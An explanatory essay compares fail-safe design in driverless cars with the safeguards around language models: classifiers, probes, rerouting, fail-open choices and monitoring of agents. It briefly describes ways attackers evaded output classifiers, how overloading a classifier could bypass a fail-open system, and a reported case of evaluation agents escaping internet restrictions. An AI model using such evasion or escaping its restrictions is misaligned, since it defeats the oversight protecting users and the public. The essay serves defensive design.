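# Which redundancy lessons from automated driving apply to language-model safeguards

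## How driverless cars and language models are protected against failure

A driverless car steers, brakes and accelerates with nobody ready to take the wheel. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions, writes software and can carry out long tasks on a computer. Both depend on a learned component whose mistakes nobody can list in advance, and engineers add other parts around it so that a single error or breakdown does not cause harm. Car engineers call this redundancy, which means providing more than one way to do a job in case one fails. Companies that deploy language models more often call it defence in depth.

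The car industry has had more time than AI developers to write down its rules. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AI developers do not yet agree on how to describe the seriousness of a bypass, which is a way of prompting (often called a jailbreak) that gets harmful output past a model's protections. Also in June 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, outlined four criteria for scoring bypasses. Whether AI developers can borrow a given practice from cars depends on why it works there, and judging that requires some knowledge of how both designs operate.

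### One fault in a driverless car

Take a robotaxi in the left lane of an American highway, and suppose that one of its computers develops a fault.

A driverless car can measure the road with three kinds of sensor. Cameras record light, radar uses the echoes of radio waves, and lidar uses the echoes of laser pulses. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) recommends combining them because each has its own strengths and drawbacks. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting the radar. But *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a single learned component that fuses all three inputs. An error in that component could spoil good data from every sensor at once.

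The computing is also duplicated. In *Look under our trunk* (2026), Waymo compares it to two independent engines that normally run in parallel as one unit, with one taking over if the other has a fault. In an older account, Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems*, the second computer has a more limited role. It runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the primary system.

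Neither arrangement helps with a fault that no check detects. Waymo (2017) described running thousands of checks every second to diagnose problems. According to *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a car that detects a critical error begins a safety manoeuvre. Otherwise, it keeps driving in a hazardous state and may crash, detect the error in a later check, or happen to recover without help.

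If a computer survives the failure, it still has to control the car, so Waymo also provides backup steering, braking and power. Törngren and colleagues assume that engineers can make most of this machinery tolerant of faults, with exceptions such as a flat tyre.

A minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a driverless vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 a person must still take over on request, but at levels 4 and 5 the vehicle has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. What counts as reaching it is not fully settled. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the concept. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the need became clear when Waymo cars appeared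 to stop in intersections and active lanes during a San Francisco power outage. Smith also notes, with regret, that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition". A May 2026 proposal to amend the draft UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

Many automotive functions are fail-safe, meaning they shut down when a fault occurs. This is adequate for lane-keeping assistance in an ordinary car because the driver is still there to steer. A driverless car has no one to take over, and at 110 km/h it could travel about 300 metres in ten seconds with nothing steering. Simply stopping could also be very risky in some places, such as the left lane of a highway or inside a tunnel, according to Törngren and colleagues. The car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning able to keep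 working after a fault for long enough to reach a safe state.

After a failure, a driverless car usually has to keep operating only briefly, because it can abandon the trip and normally stop in far less time than the rest of the trip would take. An aeroplane with a failed control computer must still fly to an airport, which is why aircraft control systems are heavily redundant.

Törngren and colleagues propose a main channel for everyday driving and a "safety supervisor", a simpler channel limited to a few manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. Because the supervisor does so little, its behaviour can be predictable enough for engineers to verify. They give three reasons to doubt the alternative of installing the main system twice. Two copies may keep the car running more of the time, but engineers still cannot show that either copy is safe. The same cause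 may make both fail. And if the designers deliberately make the two channels different, they need a rule for which one to follow when the channels disagree.

### One request to a language model

For language models, a safeguard is one component meant to prevent harmful output or action, and a stack is all the safeguards around one deployed model. Anthropic has published a good deal about the stack around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 and has since followed with newer versions. For cybersecurity, Anthropic lists four kinds of protection: access controls, safety training of the model itself, classifiers, and offline monitoring. Suppose somebody asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, which is on the company's list of prohibited uses.

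Access controls apply before the person has typed a word. Anthropic made two products from one trained network, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Our would-be extortionist gets Fable 5. (A trained network from which a developer makes a deployed model, and sometimes its safeguards too, is a base model.)

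The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or a response as allowed or blocked. In Anthropic's earlier design, an input classifier examined the request, and an output classifier examined the answer as the model produced it, without access to the request. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the company replaced this design because attackers told the model to answer in riddles or to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, and such answers can look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. The replacement, called the exchange classifier, first assesses the request and then assesses the answer in batches, together with the request.

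Fable 5 had a further variation, so its cyber safeguards do not match the textbook sequence of input check, model, output check. According to the system card, the document in which Anthropic reported its safety testing of the model, a probe screened all traffic first. A probe is a small detector that reads the deployed model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its next word. The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe is about as simple as a learned detector can be:

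p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of internal numbers, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training the researchers averaged the probe's score over a sliding window of tokens (words or pieces of words), because otherwise a single token with an abnormally high score could cause a whole harmless passage to be classified as harmful.

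When the probe flagged an exchange as suspicious, it sent the exchange to a larger classifier, which was a language model, and the two results together determined whether the system blocked it. The ransomware request should be blocked at this stage. A system's fallback is what it does instead of its normal work after it detects a fault or a harmful request. For Fable 5, the fallback on most of Anthropic's interfaces was to send the request to a weaker model.

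If the classifiers let the request through, the model may still decline it, because refusal training teaches it to turn down harmful requests. This safeguard is part of the same network that would otherwise write the ransomware. Anthropic's system card gives some idea of how well it works alone. On a set of harmful single-message requests covering 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 without its deployment-time safeguards gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with its classifiers switched on, scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The scores are probably so close because the classifiers cover only a few subjects, chiefly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while the test covered a much wider range. For many kinds of harm, then, fewer than the four listed protections apply.

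The last safeguard is the monitor, a system that reviews conversations or actions, either as they happen or afterwards, and raises alerts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a check on one exchange at a time could easily miss. Offline monitoring happens too late to withhold the ransomware, but it can help the company recognise the next attempt.

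Driverless cars and language models use redundant parts for different purposes. A car's second computer keeps a function running when the first one fails. A second classifier in a language model's safeguards provides another chance to block harmful content, and it runs even when the first classifier is working normally.

### Misses, false alarms and shared causes

A safeguard can make two kinds of error: a miss, where it lets a harmful case through, and a false alarm, where it blocks a harmless one. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin, and reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because that figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a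 false alarm, and the true share may be much lower.

For a stack of safeguards, the more important quantity is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that all of them miss. It depends on whether the safeguards tend to miss the same cases. The usual measure of this tendency is the failure correlation, φ, which is 0 when two safeguards' misses are unrelated and 1 when they miss exactly the same cases.

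The most obvious reason for protections to fail together is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections. If someone sets two plug-in alarm clocks and the power goes out overnight, neither will ring. Adding a third plug-in clock would not help, but a wind-up clock would still work. Building protections differently so that they fail on different cases is called diversity. Vyas and Xu recommend it to guard against common-cause failures, and Törngren and colleagues make it a design principle to avoid common causes between the main channel and the supervisor.

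Engineers do not treat diversity as a guarantee. Törngren and colleagues call it controversial. They cite aviation software guidance that discourages developers from relying mainly on several separately written versions of one program, because the benefit is hard to quantify. Two teams can write different code and still misunderstand the same requirement.

### Where the two cases appear to differ

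Törngren and colleagues sort the dangers to an automated car into random hardware faults, systematic faults (such as design errors), performance limits (such as sensors failing to detect an object), and situations on the road (such as another driver's carelessness). They do not include people trying to defeat the safety system. But Anthropic expected motivated people to attack Fable 5's safeguards. By 5 June 2026, a public contest to break a very similar set of safeguards on another Claude model had drawn about 100,000 attempts.

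The two kinds of safeguards also differ in how closely related their parts are. A car's camera and radar rely on different physics, but Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned several of their classifiers from Claude Haiku models to guard other Claude models, and their probe reads the activity of the model it protects. How much this relatedness matters would have to be measured.

Five differences between driverless cars and language models seem likely to affect which practices carry over from automated driving. These are still hypotheses, and one or two may prove weaker than they look.

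| Possible difference | Driverless car | Language-model stack |
|---|---|---|
| Defined safe state | A stable stop, though experts still dispute what qualifies | No single equivalent; candidates include a refusal, a weaker model or a halted task |
| Time limits | Often seconds or less, depending on speed and traffic | The system can hold text back before the user sees it; actions on a live computer may leave less time |
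| Frequency of attackers | Most faults arise without anyone intending them | People search for bypasses deliberately and repeatedly |
| Physical diversity against shared models | Sensors use different physics, though one network may fuse their data | Developers may build several safeguards from related models |
| Cost of stopping | A stop in the wrong place can endanger passengers and other traffic | Usually a request goes unanswered; an interrupted task may cost more |

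## Choosing what happens when a safeguard fires or breaks

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its designers have to decide what it will do when it can no longer drive normally. In *J3016* (2021), SAE International expects level 4 and 5 cars to perform this fallback themselves. It treats driving and fallback as distinct functions because a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other.

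The rule of deciding beforehand applies almost unchanged to language-model safeguards. For each safeguard, the people who build it can write down how the system will respond when the safeguard detects a harmful request and when the safeguard itself stops working. Choosing those responses is harder, because a language model has no equivalent of a car pulling onto the hard shoulder.

### Where a driverless car has to end up

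SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 4 car needs it when a failure prevents reliable driving, or when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as one district of a city.

This definition does not specify where the car stops. The car may stop in its current path, move out of traffic first, or return to its depot, and it may limit its speed on the way. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the latest revision of J3016, includes an explicit notice that it is not a safety standard.

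The UN rules are also flexible. They set out when a car must reach what they call a mitigated risk condition but, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, not how it gets there or where it stops. The car should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

The best choice depends on the road and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

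Engineers can rank these options in advance. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, designed a car with a main channel for normal driving and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors, an arrangement much like the safety supervisor that Törngren and colleagues proposed. The car has four degraded modes:

| Mode | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
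|---|---|---|
| Detour | The safety channel has a fault | The main channel drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | The main channel has a fault, or the car has left the conditions it was designed for | The safety channel pulls over gently |
| Safe stop | The main control computer or the main network has failed | The safety channel cuts power to the main control computer, then pulls over quickly or stops in the lane |
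| Emergency stop | Neither channel fully works | The main control computer brakes as fast as it can, without using any sensors |

The emergency stop is the crudest of these modes and needs the least working equipment. A gentle pull-over is more comfortable and usually leaves the car in a better place, but the car has to be able to detect what is around it.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

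On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators afterwards. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, the robotaxi hit the woman and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before coming to a final stop.

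Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi initially stopped after detecting the woman, but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. Smart Cities Dive, citing a technical analysis included in the law firm's report, says the car was traveling at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) when it hit her and reached up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) during the pull-over. She survived with serious injuries.

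Pulling over was much worse here than stopping in the lane, though it is normally the better fallback. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Those errors led it to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. The car therefore chose its fallback using the same faulty picture of the scene that had made a fallback necessary.

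A car sometimes needs to move after a crash, for example if it has stopped on a railway crossing. But the collision suggests that when there is reason to doubt a system's information, the system should prefer a fallback that needs less of it.

Cruise's car eventually reached a stable stop, so a record of only whether it had reached one would have shown no problem. The UN rules may have a similar gap. In April 2026, SAE proposed revising the section on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the rules do not require a report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur during the manoeuvre. Developers of language models could make the same mistake if they counted how often a fallback ran but never checked what happened to the user's work.

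### What a language model can do instead of answering

After a safeguard flags a request, the system can refuse, pause the work, ask a person to decide, or reroute the request to a weaker model. Developers often combine these responses. For agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends reviewing each sensitive action before it runs, denying unauthorised actions, and pausing ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them.

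Rerouting is the closest of the four to a car's degraded driving, because the user still gets some service. OpenAI used it for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5 covers more subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in its apps:

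1. Classifiers check every request, together with everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.
2. If a classifier flags something, the system usually runs the request again on a less capable model, in the same conversation. Biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8.
3. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it.
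4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may set off the same classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation.
5. Opus has safeguards of its own. If they also block the request, the user can edit the message and try again.

Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have no fallback until they configure one. Until then, a blocked request returns HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, along with a stated reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code could treat the request as complete.

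Rerouting reduces the danger only if the weaker model is less able to help with the harmful task, which can change as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions under its own safeguards without rerouting them, while the more capable Opus 5.5 sends requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5. A model that was once a safe fallback may therefore eventually need a fallback itself.

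The first UN regulation for an automated driving system originally limited its speed to 60 km/h, according to MarkLines, an automotive information service. The amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on minimal risk manoeuvres. AI developers could likewise review their safeguards' fallbacks whenever they release a more capable model.

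#### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic judged the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. A very broad classifier let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it worked on a narrower one. Waiting for the narrower classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

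The narrower version arrived in August 2026. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about lab results or symptoms, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

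The 85% reduction in fallbacks shows how much of the original blocking Anthropic later considered unnecessary, but it does not measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic did check that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends.

#### Telling the user

Anthropic also tried a fallback that users could not see. At launch, when Fable 5 detected certain requests about building advanced AI models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

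For most safeguards, the case for a visible fallback seems much stronger than the case for a hidden one. A user who doesn't know that an answer is worse than usual may rely on it. A driverless car in trouble turns on its hazard lights so that other drivers can allow for it, and a notice that a weaker model is answering has much the same purpose. The argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from a visible block which requests to reword.

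### How much a wrong refusal costs

Refusing when in doubt is a simple fallback for a language model, but it can still do harm. The harm from a single refusal is usually small, though a popular model may issue so many that it adds up.

Suppose that a model receives one million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that its classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are only illustrative. The classifier will wrongly block

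0.01 × (1,000,000 − 10) ≈ 10,000 harmless requests.

Even if the classifier catches all 10 harmful requests, only about one block in a thousand is correct. Harmful requests are so rare in the example that even a fairly accurate classifier would have this problem. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate by 85%, to 0.15%, the classifier would still wrongly block about 1,500 requests, or 150 for each harmful one.

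Whether this is a good bargain depends on the stakes. Let *c* be the average cost of wrongly blocking one request, and let *H* be the expected harm that the classifier prevents by blocking one harmful request, which means the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it would have happened. Blocking is worthwhile if

10*H* > 10,000*c*, or *H* > 1,000*c*.

*H* could easily be more than a thousand times *c* for requests that might help somebody make a biological weapon, but it probably isn't for requests to write insulting poems. The same false-alarm rate can therefore be acceptable for one subject and far too high for another.

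Rerouting helps by making *c* smaller. Somebody who asks what a blood test means will probably get a good answer from Opus 5 and lose very little. But a virologist who wanted the newer Fable 5 for its extra ability loses most of that benefit.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between users. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in a small share of sessions at launch, but for someone who asked only about biology, nearly every request would have triggered them. A developer should calculate false-alarm rates separately for each major group of users, especially those whose normal work resembles harmful use.

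Developers sometimes attach penalties to a block. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its restricted cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access, so one user's false alarms could stop everyone's work.

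### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Refusing a question changes nothing outside the conversation, but an agent may already have changed something by the time a safeguard fires, and stopping it then has consequences of its own.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer orders from an old database to a new one. The agent has to copy the records in batches, direct the shop's website to the new database, and then delete the old one. Halfway through the copying, the agent opens a file of old error logs that contains the text of an attempted break-in from last year, and a cybersecurity classifier fires.

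This kind of false alarm is plausible. Anthropic warns that content the user never typed can trigger a fallback, because its classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic and OpenAI also both describe blocks that interrupt the model after it has begun to respond.

If the system stops, the old database is still complete and the new one holds half of the orders. The damage at this point is small because the website still uses the old database, though somebody has to finish the copying or delete the partial copy. Stopping a little later, while the agent was redirecting the website, could do more harm. Some pages might save new orders to one database and some to the other, and the two would be hard to reconcile. A pause has the same effect as a stop until someone notices it. Asking a person works well during working hours but less well late on a weekend night. Rerouting would let the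 migration continue, but the new model may be worse at the task and would have to take over a complicated job partway through.

The better solution is to prepare the stopping points before the agent starts. Databases support transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the agent copies each batch as one transaction, an interruption can undo at most one batch. The developers can also write an ordinary script that sends the website back to the old database, copies across any orders that arrived in the meantime, and checks that nothing is missing. They should test the script before the migration begins. The script can't undo the final deletion, so it makes sense to require a person's approval for that step.

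The script should not depend on the agent. In the car that Fu and colleagues designed, the safety channel cuts power to the main control computer before it begins a safe stop, because a faulty computer might send stray commands to the brakes or steering. The corresponding step is to withdraw the agent's access to both databases before running the script. Otherwise, a misbehaving agent could interfere with its own shutdown.

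### When the safeguard itself is unavailable

A classifier will sometimes crash, lose its connection or respond too slowly to be useful. The system fails open if it then lets requests through unchecked, and fails closed if it blocks them all. Developers need to choose between these in advance, because otherwise the choice will depend on how somebody happened to write the error handling.

OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when review is unavailable in workflows that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. This is sensible for a tool that can attack computer systems, but much less obviously so for a general chatbot. In the earlier example, a working classifier wrongly blocked about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the classifier goes down and the system blocks everything, it blocks about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so *H* has to be 100 times larger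 relative to *c* to justify the blocking.

Refusal training is part of the model, so it still works during the outage. This favors failing open, because the public is exposed only to the harmful requests that the model would not decline by itself. But the example assumes that harmful requests stay rare. Attackers may rush to use the model if they learn that the classifier is down, and if they find out how to overload the classifier, they can reliably bypass it in a system that fails open.

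Fu and colleagues' design for automated cars offers a compromise between stopping at once and continuing as normal. When the safety channel has a fault, the car drives to a repair shop, and it can still make an emergency stop if the main channel develops a fault on the way. The car has in a sense failed open, but only for a short trip to a fixed destination. Similarly, a language-model system could let agents finish their current batch when a classifier goes down, but refuse to start any new high-risk task until the classifier is working again.

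This practice needs adapting for language models. A car can reasonably keep driving for a few minutes after one fault because a second, unrelated fault is unlikely in that time. An attacker can choose when to attack, so the period of reduced protection should be short and the system should not announce it.

The developer could also send all traffic to a weaker model during the outage. People could still ask about their blood tests, and nobody would have unchecked access to the stronger model's most dangerous abilities. This is attractive for subjects such as biology, where the extra risk comes mainly from the stronger model's greater skill. But the developer would need enough spare computers to run the weaker model for everyone at once, and would have to make sure that the weaker model's safeguards did not rely on the failed server.

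### Criteria for a good fallback

A fallback should be reachable from every state the system can get into, but this is hard to guarantee. Fu and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of their car's switching logic and used software to check every sequence of events the model allowed. After running for more than ten days, the software found a deadlock in an early version. The safety channel had filled the main network with messages about a faulty sensor, so the main computer could not send the command to begin a detour. Versions of the model in which the network could hold fewer waiting messages had passed every check.

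They fixed the fault and proved that the final version met all their safety requirements. The proof assumes that the car detects every fault, and it excludes combinations of faults for which no degraded mode exists. Most developers of language-model safeguards will not write such a proof, but they can list the states in which a safeguard might fire (before the answer, during it, between two actions, or in the middle of one) and test the fallback in each. They should also test it while the system is overloaded, when error messages are likely to accumulate.

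The fallback should be tolerable when a safeguard triggers it by mistake. If harmful requests are rare, most people who encounter the fallback will have done nothing wrong, so developers should design it mainly for them. A simple test is to trigger the fallback on purpose during ordinary, harmless work and ask users what problems it caused.

The response to a failure should also be independent of the part that failed. Under J3016, if a failure disables the driving system so badly that it cannot perform the fallback, a separate function of the vehicle can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy. For a language model, this means that a program outside the model should be able to block an answer or withdraw an agent's access, because a refusal that the model has to write itself is no use when the model is at fault.

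The options compare roughly as follows. The ratings are judgements, and a particular product might justify different ones.

| Fallback | Reachable from every state | Tolerable when wrong | Independent of the failed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Yes for a question; no once an agent has changed something | Usually, but the costs fall heavily on some users | Yes, if a program outside the model blocks the answer |
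| Pause | Only where the unfinished state is stable | Depends on how long the work can wait | Yes, if the agent cannot resume by itself |
| Ask a person | Only while somebody is available | Yes, because the person can overrule the alarm | Partly; the person may rely on the model's account of events |
| Reroute to a weaker model | Only where a developer has set it up | Yes for everyday questions, less so for specialists | Partly; the two models may share servers, classifiers and training |
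| Undo and stop | Only if the developers prepared it beforehand | Costs the work done since the last stopping point | Yes, if an ordinary script does it |

None of the five options is good enough in every situation, so a stack will normally need several, in a fixed order. A database agent might first ask a person, undo the current batch if nobody replies within ten minutes, and lose its access if the undo script fails. The last option should be simple enough to work when almost everything else has broken, even if it is unpleasant for the user.

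## Setting how quickly each safeguard must act

A fallback helps only if it starts in time. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause. The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within that time, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains.

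### From a fault to a hazard

Suppose that a driverless car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a fault prevents it from noticing a queue of stationary traffic 90 metres ahead. If its backup system brakes at 4 m/s², stopping takes

*t* = *v*/*a* = 20/4 = 5 seconds,

and in that time the car covers

*d* = *v*²/2*a* = 400/8 = 50 metres.

That leaves 40 metres to spare. The car travels 20 metres during each second of delay before the brakes engage, so it has two seconds to detect the fault and switch to the backup. If it takes three seconds, it hits the queue at roughly 45 km/h.

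With no reaction, the crash would happen after 4.5 seconds. Braking must start earlier than that, because by then it cannot help. Choosing the right end point is known to be difficult. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

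Engineers also have to divide the interval between the parts of the system. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for this but offers very little guidance on how to do it. One constraint is how often the checks run. In its guidance for a microcontroller, Texas Instruments recommends running them often enough for the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state within the interval. In the example above, a check that runs once a second could take half the available time just to detect a fault.

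Dividing the time is harder when many groups build the system. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) identifies this problem in commercial trucks, where many separate groups develop the electronics. A language-model stack may have the same problem if one team trains the classifier, another runs the monitor, and a third controls the servers. Each team could meet a reasonable target while the total response time was still far too long.

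For a rough idea of the time available in a car, Semiconductor Engineering's *Planning For Failures In Automotive* quotes Burkhard Huhnke of the chip-design company Synopsys. When two onboard computers disagree, he says, the car has a couple of seconds, or perhaps 10 or 15 depending on its speed, to decide to stop at the roadside. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, has more precise figures:

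| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | Counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the crash |
| Gap to the vehicle in front | At least 1.0 s at about 7 km/h, rising to 1.6 s at 60 km/h; national rules apply at higher speeds |
| A slower vehicle cuts in | The car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where *v* is the difference in speed, and the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s |
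| Lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre | Normally not in the first 3 s |
| Vehicle approaching in the next lane | Should not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change, or 3.7 m/s² during a minimum risk manoeuvre |

The first term of the cut-in rule covers braking at 6 m/s², and the extra 0.35 seconds appears to allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the total is about 1.2 seconds.

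The car must wait at least three seconds before changing lanes, presumably because a sudden swerve would surprise other drivers. There are exceptions, such as when the hard shoulder is about to end. The regulation also allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so a faster car needs a more capable fallback.

The UN has since adopted another supplement to this regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The limits in the table apply to a system with a driver on board and may not apply to driverless cars, which the UN covers in separate 2026 rules.

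### Why a chat system can usually wait

Unlike a car, which keeps moving while its computers work out what to do, a chat system can usually delay its response while its safeguards run, because text held on a server does no harm before anyone sees it.

OpenAI uses this extra time for some cybersecurity and biology requests to certain versions of GPT-5.6. In Codex, its coding tool, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks. If the check clears the response, it continues. Otherwise, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model that doesn't use this check.

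Delays, like false alarms, affect some users more than others. If many of an account's recent requests look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on everything the account sends, including requests about unrelated subjects. If each check took three seconds, a security researcher could wait that long on every request. This is irritating but much less harmful than a wrong refusal, so a slow, accurate check before output will often be better than a fast, crude one.

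A check that runs before a model outputs a response, or before an agent takes an action, can prevent all of the resulting harm, provided that it detects that the response or action is harmful.

A check that runs during output can block only text that has not yet appeared. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* describes probes that help interrupt violations in real time. How much harmful text the user sees before the interruption depends on how far the check lags behind the display. Suppose a model displays 50 words a second and the check runs two seconds behind. The user may see 100 harmful words before the system stops the model, which could be enough to reveal a password or the key step in a recipe. Delaying the display by two seconds would close this gap, and the user would barely notice.

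Later review cannot take back an answer that somebody has read, but it can limit repetition, since the developer can suspend the account or retrain a classifier on the example. It can also prevent harm that would occur well after the output. A person planning an attack may need weeks to carry it out, and an agent that has escaped its restrictions may not do any damage for hours.

### How long OpenAI takes to notice and stop an agent

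In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, they then accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since published several time limits for its monitoring, which can be used to estimate how much an agent could do before somebody stopped it.

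OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, set out the new design:

1. Probes run at every token the model generates.
2. When a probe finds something concerning, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour.
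3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity coming to its attention.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the last rule, a team that is still unsure after half an hour has to pause the job. This prevents a dangerous job from running indefinitely while the team remains unsure, but it will also stop some harmless jobs.

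OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered, though the share varied substantially between workloads. It would presumably be much higher if the expensive investigators examined everything.

The design had changed by October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic now go straight to a reviewing model instead of passing through the probes first. The reviewing model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Where paging is switched on, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

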